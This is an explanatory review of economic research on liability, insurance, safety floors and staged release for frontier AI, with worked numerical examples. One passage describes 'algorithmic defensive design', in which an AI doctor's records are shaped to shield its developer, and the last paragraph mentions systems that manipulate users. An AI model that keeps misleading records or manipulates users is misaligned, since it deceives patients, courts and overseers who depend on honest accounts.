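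American Nuclear Insurers is good evidence that insurers can estimate a rare risk when their own money depends on it. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants, and adds a surcharge for those it considers riskier. Its ratings correlate with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's reports and with a safety index that the industry usually keeps private. These correlations show that the insurer can tell safe plants from unsafe ones, but not that the surcharges made any plant safer.

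The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 happened at an insured plant. Afterwards the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and grades plants, and a mutual insurer, which its policyholders own. The mutual covers only members of the institute and uses its inspections to set premiums. Trout considers this an unusually successful case of self-regulation. It is unclear how much insurance contributed, since the government could also revoke licences. In one case, the institute pushed out a plant owner's top executives by passing its warnings to the regulator.

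*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024), a short workshop paper, proposes the same combination for AI. Developers of frontier models would have to carry insurance and would face strict, limited and exclusive liability for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Exclusive liability means that victims could sue only the developer. This reduces litigation and lets insurers commit all their capacity to one policy instead of spreading it over every company involved.

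Trout defends the cap by arguing that bankruptcy already limits what a developer pays, so a cap set well above its wealth, with insurance up to the cap, is an improvement. Trout also thinks that a cap far above $200bn would lead to fewer releases rather than more careful ones. The $10bn example supports this on a smaller scale. With a $6bn cap and premiums that fall as care increases, the developer would still spend $100m on safety, because its total cost would be $130m, compared with $140m if it spent $20m. But it would release models that earn between $130m and $150m, which it would withhold if it were liable for the full harm. The cap saves this careful developer $20m in premiums. A developer that spent nothing on safety would save $200m, so the subsidy is largest for the most dangerous developers.

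### Whether frontier AI meets the conditions

Trout argued in a 2024 paper that developers needed insurance partly because they could not pay for a catastrophe. The longer 2025 preprint reached a different conclusion, which Trout says came as a surprise. It examines what stops firms in any industry from taking enough care, and whether insurers are able and willing to correct the problem.

Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20bn for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions, so a $20bn bill would not bankrupt them. It probably would bankrupt smaller start-ups, and Trout thought OpenAI's survival would depend on whether investors put in more money. Trout used OpenAI's March 2025 valuation of $300bn, but Reuters reported in September 2026 that the company was seeking funding at a valuation of about $1.4tn.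 A higher valuation would not necessarily give OpenAI the cash to pay, though, and it could collapse after an accident.

The $20bn test covers only losses that insurers could pay for. A company with $300bn could not pay for a $1tn catastrophe, and commercial insurance would not solve that problem. But the result weakens the usual argument for compulsory insurance, because a developer that can pay for the $10bn accident already spends $100m on safety under strict liability, and insurance at a fair price would not change that amount.

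The argument for insuring the richest developers therefore has to rest on other reasons they might be careless. Trout lists the race for market share, safety research that rivals can copy, a shared reputation that one firm's accident could ruin, and overconfident founders.

Insurance could help most directly with overconfidence. Suppose a developer can pay the full $10bn but believes that every accident probability is a tenth of its true value. Under strict liability, it expects total costs, including damages, of $40m if it spends $20m on safety and $105m if it spends $100m, so it spends $20m. An insurer with accurate estimates would charge a premium of $200m if the developer spent $20m on safety and $50m if it spent $100m, so the developer would spend $100m. Insurance corrects overconfidence only if the insurer's estimates are better than the developer's.

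Fair premiums would do less to curb the race between developers. Trout accepts that a developer that skimps on safety to get ahead would face the same trade-off as before. Insurers could help only by acting directly, for example by setting minimum safety practices or paying for research. They have some reason to do this because they do not care which customer wins. Trout expects the result to be a minimum level of safety rather than the ideal level of care.

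Whether insurers can estimate the risk is the hardest question. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who studied cyber insurance, doubt that insurers could tell one AI developer's risk from another's. Trout replies that insurers could require specific precautions, and that even crude prices based on a company's size and customers would discourage excessive activity. But such prices ignore how careful a developer is, as the flat premium in the table does, so without a large deductible or strict conditions they could make developers less careful.

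Insurers' record on other catastrophes is mixed. Life insurers had planned for pandemics and coped well with COVID-19, but business interruption insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily. Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, US insurers usually included terrorism in standard commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5bn, and the price per dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport then rose more than 275-fold. Trout concludes that insurers price risks reasonably well once they recognise them. AI catastrophe is a recognised risk, but insurers have almost no loss data from which to estimate it.

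Trout thinks a mandate that covered many companies for about $100m each would achieve little, because insurers would exclude catastrophes and the largest developers would meet it through captives, which are insurance companies that they own. Trout would instead require only the few leading developers to insure, for about $2bn or more, against specific catastrophes that insurers could not exclude, and would not accept captives. In the example, a developer that owns $2bn and holds a $2bn policy has $4bn at stake, but would still spend only $20m on safety. It would need a policy of more than about $3.3bn before it chose to spend $100m.

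Few insurers would sell such a policy voluntarily. The insurers Trout consulted suggested that a few might offer cover of a few hundred million dollars for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit. In the example, the fair price is 5% for a developer that takes no care and 0.5% for a careful one, so most of what a careful developer paid would reflect the insurer's uncertainty. Trout expects the market to fail for cover much above $500m. Governments could then encourage developers to form a mutual, as nuclear operators did, or force insurers to set up a joint pool.

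Either arrangement would probably be a monopoly. One advantage is that a single insurer keeps the benefit of any safety research it funds. But under a negligence rule, it could also save money by keeping industry standards low, since customers that met a low standard would owe nothing. Trout therefore thinks compulsory insurance works better with strict liability.

### What insurers exclude, and who pays for cover

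According to Trout, insurance brokers generally expected existing policies to pay for most of the AI losses that had occurred by 2025, such as those from false answers and copyright infringement. Very few policies mentioned AI. Courts usually resolve unclear wording in the customer's favour, so insurers that don't want to cover AI have good reason to exclude it explicitly. More of them did so during 2025. In November, an insurance trade association reported that Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, was about to introduce exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Specialist start-ups and some established insurers, including Munich Re, have begun to sell separate AI cover, but only for small and medium-sized losses.

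Catastrophes were largely uninsured even before the new exclusions. Trout says existing policies almost always exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure, and cap the payment for any single claim. A serious AI-assisted attack on a power grid could fall under several of these exclusions at once.

Geistfeld warns that strict liability could leave potential victims worse off because they would pay for overlapping insurance. Many people who suffer injuries already have health insurance. If businesses also buy liability insurance for the same injuries, they pass its cost on to customers through higher prices.

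Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI product causes $100 of injuries per customer each year, and that health insurers pay for them at an administrative cost of $10. Customers pay $110 in total. Strict liability then makes the product safer, cutting injuries to $80. If each dollar of compensation costs another dollar in expenses, as in the estimates that Shavell cites, the product's price rises by $160. Even if health insurers recovered every dollar from the liability insurers and cut their premiums to match, customers would be $50 worse off. Strict liability would have to cut injuries to below $55 to leave customers better off.

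This objection is strongest for frequent injuries to customers who are already insured. It is much weaker for a catastrophe that harms people who didn't buy the product and whose own policies may exclude the loss. It also depends on how much of the harm strict liability would prevent, which nobody has measured for AI.

### Making rivals pay for the excess

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that when a frontier developer causes a catastrophe it can't pay for, the other frontier developers, rather than an insurer, should cover the remaining damages. The proposal is based on state guaranty funds, through which US insurers pay the claims of a competitor that fails. Friedman hopes that developers would then monitor one another and share safety technology.

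If five developers have $2bn each and one causes the $10bn accident, that developer loses everything, and the other four split the remaining $8bn equally, which takes all their money too. The victims receive full compensation. But the developer that caused the accident loses only $2bn, the same as under ordinary strict liability, so when it considers its own accidents it still chooses to spend $20m on safety.

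But the developer now also helps pay for its rivals' accidents. If each of the four rivals has a 2% chance of an accident, the developer expects to pay $160m. If they all spend $100m on safety and each one's risk falls to 0.5%, it expects to pay $40m.

This gives the five developers a reason to bargain. When one developer raises its spending from $20m to $100m, it pays $80m more and lowers its own expected loss by $30m, leaving it $50m worse off. Each of its four rivals also saves $30m, so together they gain $120m and could cover its $50m loss. Unlike future victims, the rivals are able to make such an offer. If all five took the extra care, each one's expected cost would fall from $220m to $150m, which matches the cost to society.

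The agreement would be hard to enforce. A developer that secretly went back to spending $20m would save $80m and lose only $30m. The scheme therefore improves safety only if developers can check on one another and punish cheating.

Friedman's actual proposal would make riskier developers pay a larger share, based on a formula that might use computing power, model size and AI revenue. A formula that could measure care would give developers a reason to be careful even without monitoring. In the example, a developer that cut its own risk to 0.5% while its rivals stayed at 2% would owe about 8% of a rival's excess instead of a quarter. This would save it roughly $110m, more than the extra care costs. (Its rivals would then owe more than they have, so the victims would not receive full compensation.) However, the inputs Friedman suggests measure size rather than care, so a developer could lower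 its share by training a smaller model or selling less, but not by making the same model safer.

Friedman considers it cleanest for rivals to start paying only when the responsible developer has nothing left, but worries that bankruptcy could destroy a company close to a safety breakthrough or hand its technology to someone less careful. Having rivals start paying at a fixed threshold would avoid that but weaken the developer's incentive to take care. If rivals took over after the first $500m, the developer in the example would spend nothing on safety, because even $20m of care is worthwhile only when the developer has at least $0.67bn at stake. Friedman suggests treating the rivals' payments as loans that the responsible developer must repay, which would restore part of the incentive if the developer survived.

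Shared liability has the same limit on a larger scale, because the industry can't pay more than its combined wealth. Friedman cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16tn. The scheme also depends on courts first holding developers liable, as Friedman acknowledges.

The second layer of nuclear insurance makes operators pay for one another's accidents. According to Trout, Congress created it in 1975, but operators did not set up an effective system for policing one another until after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, when they also began paying premiums to their mutual in advance. Four years is a short trial, but it suggests that sharing the cost of a possible future accident may not be enough to make companies monitor one another. Friedman's more hopeful example is large US law firms, which compete for clients but have formed mutuals to insure one another. Monitoring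 might be harder for AI developers than for either group, because a developer that let rivals inspect its safety work could also reveal how it builds its models.

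## Placing the duty on the model developer or on the firm that uses the model

In the examples so far, one developer trained a model, released it and paid for the harm, but many AI products involve a second firm. Harvey, for instance, sells an AI assistant for lawyers that it made by training OpenAI's models further on legal data. Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025) call this arrangement an AI supply chain in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*. Lawmakers must decide whether a safety duty should fall on the developer, the deployer (the firm that adapts a model or uses it in a product or service), or both. Economists who have modelled the choice disagree, mostly because they make different assumptions about the firms' contract and about what each firm can see of the other's work.

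### A safety floor for the deployer alone

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, treat the problem as a game with five steps:

1. The regulator announces minimum safety levels, or floors, for the model that the developer hands over, for the finished product, or for both.
2. The two firms agree how to split the revenue.
3. The developer builds the model and chooses its performance and safety.
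4. The deployer improves the model for its own field or walks away, in which case neither firm earns anything.
5. The finished product earns revenue, which rises with its performance and safety, and the firms split it as agreed.

The simplest version leaves out performance. Suppose each point of safety in the finished product brings in $1m, raising safety by n points costs $10,000 times n², and the firms split the revenue equally. The numbers come from the paper's worked example, converted into dollars.

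| Floor for developer | Floor for deployer | Safety at handover | Final safety | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 25 | 50 | $18.75m | $18.75m |
| None | 40 | 0 | 40 | $20m | $4m |
| None | 49 | 0 | 49 | $24.5m | $0.5m |
| None | 100 | 29 | 100 | $41.4m | $0 |
| 50 | 100 | 50 | 100 | $25m | $25m |

Without regulation, the developer and the deployer each add 25 points of safety. Each stops there because the 25th point costs it about $0.5m, which is its half of the extra revenue. The deployer adds 25 points however safe the model is when it receives it. If the developer did no safety work, the finished product would have only 25 points, and the developer would earn $12.5m instead of $18.75m.

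A floor of 49 removes this penalty. The deployer has to reach 49 points even if it starts from zero, and it agrees because it still makes $0.5m. The developer loses $0.5m of revenue but saves the $6.25m it was spending on safety. Final safety falls from 50 to 49, or to 40 if the floor is 40. Any floor between 37.5 and 50 reduces safety in this way, and the lowest floors in that range reduce it most. Below 37.5, the developer would lose too much revenue by cutting its safety work, so it keeps spending as before.

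The split in the table is fixed at half. If the firms instead choose the split that maximizes their joint profit under a floor of 49, the developer's share rises to about 88%. Final safety is still 49, and the deployer makes no profit.

Laufer and colleagues prove that, when costs have this squared form, every revenue split that gives both firms a share has some weak floor on the deployer that backfires. The range of harmful floors is wider when the developer takes more of the revenue. They also simulated nearly 50,000 games in which the firms choose performance as well as safety, and again found backfiring when the floor was just below the unregulated level and fell mainly on the deployer. When only the deployer faced a floor, the developer tended to spend only on performance and leave safety to the deployer.

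### Why floors on both firms can raise their profits

In the last row of the table, both floors are strict, final safety doubles, and each firm makes $6.25m more than it did without regulation. The unregulated firms did too little safety work for their own good because each paid the full cost of its own improvements but received only half of the revenue from them. Their joint profit is highest when each adds 50 points. They could promise each other to do so, but without the floors the promise wouldn't be credible, because once the developer had done its part, the deployer would earn more by stopping at 25. Laufer and colleagues prove that raising both floors slightly above the unregulated levels makes both firms better off however they split the revenue, and suggest that this may be why some AI companies ask for regulation.

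The fourth row suggests a less flattering reason. When only the deployer faces the floor of 100, the developer makes $41.4m, because it can leave most of the safety work to a deployer that is barely willing to stay in business. A developer with this much influence over the law would ask for strict rules on uses of AI and none on models.

The result that both firms gain depends on two assumptions. The first is that customers pay for safety, so every point of it brings in revenue. If the harm fell on strangers and customers did not care about it, the same floors would only add to the firms' costs, though they might still be worth having to protect the strangers. The second is that the two firms can't write the safety levels into an enforceable contract. This assumption is a little awkward because a regulator can enforce a floor only if it can measure safety, and the firms could then probably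 use the same measurement in their contract.

### Why another model finds no backfiring

Tsoy (2026), in the preprint *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, reaches a different conclusion about floors on deployers. In Tsoy's model, one developer sells access to several competing deployers, such as travel agencies that run customer chatbots. The developer first decides how much safety training to do. Each deployer then bargains over its access fee, does further safety training with its own data, and competes with the others for customers. Only deployers bear the cost of accidents, such as a chatbot giving bad legal advice about a cancelled booking. The developer still has a reason to invest in safety because deployers will pay more for a safer AI model.

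In this setting, a safety floor on deployers never reduces the developer's investment and sometimes raises it. Tsoy attributes the contrast with Laufer and colleagues to their stylised cost function and their lack of a direct model of competition and bargaining. Laufer and colleagues do model bargaining, but at a different time, and this difference in timing seems to matter more than competition.

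Suppose the two firms in the table agreed on a fixed fee after the developer had built the model, and split the joint gain equally. Without a floor, the deployer would add 50 points, because it would keep all of the revenue from each point. The developer would supply 25 and make $18.75m. With a floor of 74, just below the resulting total of 75, a developer that did no safety work would leave the deployer to spend $54.8m reaching the floor. The joint gain would be only $19.2m and the developer's fee $9.6m, so the developer does better to keep investing. In the original game, the developer could push work onto the deployer without losing any of its share, because the firms had already fixed the split. The floor does not backfire in this example, and competition between deployers is not the reason, because there is only one.

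A split agreed in advance fits two firms that form a partnership before the model exists. Deployers probably more often buy access to a finished model, and a fee agreed afterwards fits that case.

The papers also differ in how deployers respond to a safer model. Under the squared costs in Laufer and colleagues' model, the deployer adds the same amount whatever it receives. Tsoy's deployers aim for a fixed total instead, because each unit of safety data costs them the same but helps less than the one before. If their target is 100 units and the developer supplies 40, each deployer adds 60. A floor of 90 changes nothing because they already reach 100, while a floor of 130 makes them do more themselves or pay the developer to do it. The developer's work saves them more of their own under the higher floor, so it is worth more to them and the developer's investment can rise.

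Because of the same behaviour, a moderate floor on the developer doesn't make the product safer. If the regulator orders the developer to supply 70 units, the deployers cut their own contribution to 30 and the total stays at 100, so only an order above 100 raises safety. A moderate order can still raise the industry's profit, since one round of training by the developer replaces work that every deployer would otherwise repeat. In Laufer and colleagues' model, by contrast, a floor on the developer alone raises final safety, because the deployer adds its usual 25 points on top. Neither paper uses data on what deployers do, and the effect of a floor may vary with the type of risk. A travel agency can train a chatbot to stop giving legal advice, but it probably can't make up for a developer's failure to remove a dangerous capability.

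Tsoy also finds that, without regulation, the developer may invest less in safety than would be best for the industry. Its safety work benefits every deployer, but it bargains with them one at a time and receives only part of the gain from each. The deployers would be willing to pay for more safety as a group, but the bargaining gives them no way to act together. A government could subsidise the developer's safety work, perhaps with a tax on the same firms. Floors don't need public money, but strict ones cut profits and could slow adoption or drive the developer out of the market. The model assumes that regulators enforce floors perfectly, and it leaves out catastrophic risks.

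### When the developer passes liability on

Moving liability between the developer and the deployer may change very little. Suppose that for every thousand customers, a deployer pays $30 in access fees and expects $10 in accident costs. If a new law makes the developer pay $6 of the accident costs, the developer raises its fee to $36, and the deployer's total expected cost is still $40. In an extension of the model, Tsoy finds that how a given amount of liability is split between the firms affects the fees but not safety investment or anyone's profit.

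The effect is different when liability is new, meaning that the law makes the developer pay for harm that neither firm paid for before. Accidents become more expensive, which makes safety work more valuable, but the extra cost also shrinks the market, leaving less revenue to protect. Investment in safety rises if safety work can remove most of the new cost, and may fall if it can't.

The law's choice of firm is irrelevant only if the two firms can bargain over everything that matters and both can pay damages. In the extension, they negotiate the deployer's safety work along with the fee, and the deployer can see how much the developer has invested. If the deployer is judgment-proof, meaning it cannot pay the damages it owes, moving part of its liability to a wealthy developer would increase the liability the two firms actually face.

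Developers sometimes take on liability voluntarily. In 2023, Microsoft promised to protect paying customers sued for copyright infringement over material its AI software generated.

### Liability for hallucinations

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025), a University of Barcelona working paper, drops the assumption that the deployer can see how much the developer has invested. The deployer is a professional, such as a doctor or an engineer, who uses an AI system to decide whether to do something risky. The professional can pay to check the AI's answer, and the developer can pay to make the system more accurate. Customers know the general state of the technology but not what this developer has done to improve on it.

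Suppose that an engineering firm earns $4m if it goes ahead with a design. There is a 30% chance that the design is dangerous, in which case it does $20m of harm to other people and costs the firm another $4m in lost reputation. Without further information, the firm would drop the project. It asks an AI system, which is reliable half the time and gives the right answer. The rest of the time it hallucinates, and its answer is no better than a coin toss. For $0.2m, the firm can check the answer, which exposes 80% of hallucinations. (Apart from the 50%, these are the paper's illustrative values, put into millions of dollars.)

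If the AI approves the design, the chance that the design is dangerous drops to 12.5%. The table shows the firm's expected gain in that case.

| Who pays for the harm | Firm's gain without checking | Firm's gain with checking |
|---|---|---|
| The firm | $1.0m | $1.9m |
| The developer | $3.5m | $2.4m |

A firm checks the AI's answer if it is liable for the $20m, but not if it can pass that on to the developer, because checking costs money and sometimes stops a profitable project. The firm risks a $4m loss of reputation either way, but that alone is too little to make it check.

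Liability has the opposite effect on the developer. Customers can't see extra accuracy, so they won't pay more for it, and a developer that is not liable spends nothing on it. With the paper's illustrative cost function, a liable developer would raise the system's reliability from 50% to about 63%. With all harm compensated, the two firms' combined gain from the average project is $1.12m when the firm using the model is liable and $0.99m when the developer is, because in this case checking is worth more than the added accuracy.

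Which liability rule is better changes as the technology improves. If the system is reliable 80% of the time before the developer does anything, a project is worth $2.04m with the firm liable and $2.19m with the developer liable. By the paper's formulas, the better rule switches from firm to developer liability at a baseline reliability of roughly 65%. De Chiara and colleagues prove more generally that making the professional liable can be better only if it leads to checking, and that above some baseline accuracy, making the developer liable is always better. A legislature that wrote the best rule for today's systems might therefore need to change it later.

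Some of their other results are counterintuitive. When a professional's reputation matters a great deal, making the developer liable can reduce the use of AI. Professionals know they would not check the AI's answers if someone else paid for the harm, so they use it less for fear that a wrong answer would damage their reputation. People who are better at spotting hallucinations can also get less accurate systems, because the developer relies on them to catch the systems' mistakes.

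One compromise is to make the developer liable only if the professional checked the answer. De Chiara and colleagues find that this removes most of the case for making professionals liable outright. The exception is when reputation matters little and a court can't tell what the check revealed, because a professional could then find a hallucination, go ahead anyway and leave the developer liable. The compromise also leads professionals to check too much, sometimes only to avoid liability. When the system is accurate enough that professionals don't check, the developer escapes liability and has no reason to improve the system. Dividing liability between the two gives each the right kind of incentive, but a weaker one.

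All of this depends on customers not being able to observe accuracy. De Chiara and colleagues find that if customers could observe it, making the professional liable would be enough, because professionals would pay more for a more accurate system and the developer would invest the right amount to earn the higher price. This is close to Tsoy's result that the market can pass liability from one firm to the other. A credible independent test of accuracy would therefore achieve some of what developer liability does, at least for harms that professionals can afford to pay for.

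### Medical AI and the record that courts use

Doctors are a useful test case because the law already holds them responsible for their decisions. In *Optimal Liability Rules for Combined Human-AI Health Care Decisions*, Chopard and Musy (2025) study harm that both the maker of a medical AI system and the doctor using it could help prevent. They find that strict liability for the maker combined with fault-based liability for the doctor leads both to take the right amount of care. The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, took that approach. Making only the doctor liable has the same effect in their model. If De Chiara and colleagues are right, that rule would leave the maker with little reason to improve a system whose accuracy doctors couldn't judge.

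*Optimal Medical Liability for AI* (Chan, 2026), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, considers an AI system that acts as the doctor. In this case, the best liability rule depends on the record that a court, insurer or regulator can use to assign responsibility: the inputs, logs, warnings, prescriptions, follow-up instructions and outcomes.

Suppose that an AI doctor prescribes a drug to prevent strokes and the patient has a stroke. The dose may have been wrong, the patient may have skipped pills, or the illness may have got worse regardless. If the record can tell these apart, a court can charge the developer for the AI's errors alone, and the developer has the right incentive. If the record shows only a prescription and a stroke, damages large enough to make the developer careful will also compensate patients who skipped their pills. No rule may then give both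 sides the right incentive. (Patients have strong reasons of their own to avoid a stroke, so in this example the problem may be mild.)

When several causes combine, Chan argues that courts should ask how much responsibility the AI bears at the margin instead of looking for the most likely cause. Suppose that a wrong dose raises the risk of a stroke from 4% to 6%. The illness is still the most likely cause of a given stroke, so a court that looked only for that cause would never hold the developer liable for the wrong dose. Holding the developer liable for the extra two percentage points of risk would preserve its incentive to get the dose right. The best rule in Chan's model depends on what the record can show, and may be strict liability, negligence, shared fault, a kind of warranty, protection from lawsuits for developers that meet set conditions, or no liability at all.

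The developer can also design what the AI records so as to reduce its own liability. Doctors who fear lawsuits sometimes order unnecessary tests, and Chan describes a software version of this, called algorithmic defensive design. An AI doctor might, for example, attach the same warning to every prescription so that the record always shows that the patient was warned. It might ask patients whether they took their pills but keep no log of its own uncertainty about the dose. A human doctor can write misleading notes too, but a developer's single design choice affects every patient the AI treats.

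This problem affects any rule that depends on evidence of what happened, including the compromise that makes the developer liable only if the professional checked. The proof of checking may be in logs kept by the developer's own software. Chan treats regulation partly as a way to change what gets recorded. Before anyone decides who should pay, a regulator could specify what an AI doctor must log, and the work on hallucinations suggests that this would make more liability rules workable.

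### Competition and subsidies in the same supply chain

Governments can also influence the two firms through competition policy and subsidies. Qian and colleagues, in a preprint, model one developer that charges two competing deployers for fine-tuning and for using the finished models. They study consumer surplus, the difference between what a product is worth to consumers and what they pay for it. Their model covers product quality in general, including how often a system hallucinates, but not harm to third parties.

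Policies that increase price competition, such as making prices easier to compare, may reduce quality, because lower prices leave deployers with less to gain from fine-tuning. Qian and colleagues find that such policies help consumers only when computing or data preparation is expensive. Subsidies for computing, which several Chinese cities offer, help consumers only when these costs are low. As computing gets cheaper, price competition may therefore stop helping consumers and subsidies may start to. Price competition and subsidies can sometimes leave consumers and all the firms better off. Policies that increase competition on quality, such as action against false claims about AI products, always help consumers. They also raise the developer's profit and lower the deployers', so deployers have reason to oppose them.

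## Testing before full release when the harms are disputed

The earlier examples mostly assumed that developers, insurers and courts agreed on the probability of an accident, but people who study advanced AI disagree widely about its risks. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, cite work by Karger and colleagues in which the 25th and 75th percentile estimates of AI's extreme risks differ by a factor of about 100. A government facing that much disagreement can delay the technology until it knows more, allow full release and watch what happens, or let a small group use it first.

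### Learning by waiting and learning by use

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study an economy in which many sectors decide when to switch to a productive new technology that might cause a disaster. Society learns about the danger over time, regardless of how many sectors have switched. Waiting helps because a sector that has not switched can still avoid the technology if it turns out to be dangerous. They find that the best path of adoption is gradual and usually convex, starting slowly and then speeding up.

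They also find that when the damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster technical progress calls for slower adoption. An invented example shows one way this can happen. A hospital chain can install an AI system now or wait a year, by which time it will know whether the system is dangerous. Installing it now earns an extra $1m this year. There is a 20% chance that the system is dangerous. If it is, and the chain has already installed it, the chain cannot remove it and will suffer a net loss next year of four times what the system then produces. If the system still produces $1m next year, the expected loss is $0.8m and the chain should install it now. If its output doubles, the expected loss is $1.6m and the chain should wait. Waiting gives up the same $1m in both cases, but the possible loss grows with the system's output.

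Firms that do not pay for all the damage a technology causes adopt it at the wrong pace. Acemoglu and Lensman find that applying the same rule to every sector helps but is generally not enough. A uniform tax, for example, would charge the same rate on software that recommends films and software that runs a power grid.

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, questions the assumption that regulators can learn about AI's harms simply by waiting. In *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (2025), he considers harms that regulators discover only when people use AI in the real world. Delaying adoption then postpones the benefits without revealing the harms, so the need to learn generally favours faster adoption. The argument is stronger if society can reverse adoption once it finds a problem.

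These two results are compatible because they answer the same question under different assumptions about where evidence comes from. Some evidence about AI arrives with time, such as research on safety methods or experience in other countries, and some comes only from use. Gans's argument also leaves open how much use is necessary. If 10,000 users would reveal the same harms as a million, a small trial is better than either a long delay or a quick general release. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, a June 2024 opinion piece, Gans recommended small-scale experiments of this kind instead of a pause in AI development.

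### A developer that expects less harm than society does

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) analyse trials before full release in their preprint *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. They start from the disagreement among AI's pioneers. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about the technology, while Yann LeCun considers the warnings overblown. Sam Altman of OpenAI accepts that the risks are real but thinks the only way to deal with them is "to ship product and learn".

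Their model has one developer and two periods. In the first period, the developer can release its system to everyone, keep it back, or run a beta test with a limited group of users. In the second, it decides whether to release the system to everyone, knowing what the first period revealed. The developer is more optimistic than society about the harm, and neither side persuades the other by arguing.

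Let v be the value of the system to one user, after subtracting any harm the user expects to suffer personally. Each extra user also does some harm to everyone in the population of N people. Society expects this harm to be Hs per person, and the developer expects it to be Hd, which is smaller. The developer is a monopolist and can charge the full v. With no regulation, it releases the system to everyone if

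v ≥ χHd

where χ measures how much of the harm falls on the developer itself. It is zero if the developer is unaffected and one if it suffers as much as an ordinary person. A planner, meaning an imaginary decision-maker who wants the social optimum, would release the system only if

v ≥ (N + χ)Hs

The planner's condition is stricter because it includes the harm to all N people and because it uses society's higher estimate. Liability or a tax can correct the first difference by charging the developer for the harm to others, but the second difference remains.

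For example, suppose that using a system for one period is worth $10 to each user. The system is either harmless or does $30 of harm to other people per user. Society puts the chance of harm at 50%, but the developer puts it at 20%. The developer is liable for all the harm and isn't otherwise affected by it. It expects to pay $6 in damages per user, so it releases the system for an expected gain of $4 per user, while society expects to lose $5.

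A test on 10,000 of the million potential users would settle whether the system is harmful, and so would a full release. In either case, the developer withdraws a harmful system before the second period, because it would owe $30 for every $10 it earned. The table shows totals across both periods.

| Decision in the first period | Expected gain if the chance of harm is 20% (developer's view) | Expected gain if it is 50% (society's view) |
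|---|---|---|
| Release to one million people | $12m | $0 |
| Test on 10,000 people | $8.04m | $4.95m |
| Never release | $0 | $0 |

The test costs society $50,000, because 10,000 people use a system with an expected loss of $5 each. It has a 50% chance of leading to a safe release worth $10m, so the knowledge it provides is worth $5m. An immediate release would provide the same knowledge at a cost of $5m, exactly what it is worth. The example fits Gans's point that use has value as a source of information, but a small test provides that information at a hundredth of the cost.

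### Why a tax depends on what the developer believes

Liability for all the harm works like a Pigouvian tax that the government collects after it measures the harm. Guerreiro and colleagues prove that such a tax leads to the social optimum if the developer and society have the same beliefs. In the example, a developer that also thought the chance of harm was 50% would run the test without being ordered to, because it would expect to lose $5 per user if it released immediately.

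A developer that thinks its system has a 20% chance of being harmful expects to owe too little to deter immediate release. Courts could raise the damages, but how much they would need to depends on how optimistic the developer is. Damages above $50 per user would stop the immediate release if the developer put the chance at 20%, but they would have to exceed $200 if it put the chance at 5%. No increase in damages would deter a developer that was certain its system was harmless, which limits what Weil's proposed punitive damages could do.

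The government could instead charge for the expected harm in advance, using society's estimate. The fee would be $15 per user in the first period. In the second, it would be zero if the test showed that the system was harmless and $30 if it showed that the system was harmful. With this fee, the developer in the example runs the 10,000-person test instead of releasing the system immediately.

The fee stops working so well when the size of the test matters. An optimistic developer expects good news, so it puts too high a value on getting the results and will pay to test on too many people. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, a test on n people produces an answer with probability (n/κ)^α, where κ is the number of testers that guarantees an answer and α is between zero and one. With both periods equally important, the best number of testers is

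n = κ(αV/(cκ))^(1/(1−α))

up to a maximum of κ. Here V is the expected gain from being able to release the system later, and c is the expected loss on each tester.

Suppose that certainty requires 800,000 testers and α is one half, so that 200,000 testers give an even chance of an answer. For society, V is $5m and c is $5, so the best test has 312,500 testers. The next table shows what developers with different beliefs would do.

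| Developer's estimate of the chance of harm | Testers with a $15 fee | Testers with a $17 fee | Fee that leads to 312,500 testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 800,000 | 408,000 | $18 |
| 40% | 450,000 | 230,000 | $16 |
| 50% | 312,500 | 159,000 | $15 |

Guerreiro and colleagues show that the government could reach the optimum by adjusting the fee to each developer's beliefs, as in the last column. But it cannot observe those beliefs, and if it asked, every developer would claim to be worried about the harm to get the $15 fee. With a single fee per user, the government can at best balance the mistakes of different developers, some of whom will test on too many people and others on too few.

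A limit on the number of users avoids the problem. The regulator lets the developer sell to at most 312,500 people in the first period, then approves a general release or orders a withdrawal after the test. With no fee, each developer in the table earns $10 per tester, so it fills the quota. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developers believe, because they all want to sell at least as many copies as the quota allows. Guerreiro and colleagues prove that this two-stage rule reaches the social optimum. If the expected harm is low enough to satisfy the planner's condition from the start, the regulator skips the test and allows a full release.

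Weitzman's comparison of prices and quantities depended on the government's uncertainty about the cost of compliance. Guerreiro and colleagues favour quantities because the government does not know the firms' beliefs. They concede that a more complicated tax could do as well as their rule. That tax would take all of a developer's revenue unless the developer sold exactly the right number of copies, so it would in effect be a quota.

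The two-stage rule also works when developers cannot pay for the harm they do. In an appendix, Guerreiro and colleagues cap what a developer can owe at its sales revenue. A developer that agrees with society about the 50% chance would then owe at most $10 of the $30 harm, so it expects to pay $5 per user and releases the system immediately. The quota still has the same effect because it does not depend on anyone's ability to pay.

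Another extension covers harm to the users themselves. If people underestimate how much a system manipulates them or weakens their skills, they pay more for it than it is worth to them, and the developer has no reason to correct the mistake. This widens the gap between the developer's choice and the social optimum, but Guerreiro and colleagues find the two-stage rule still works.

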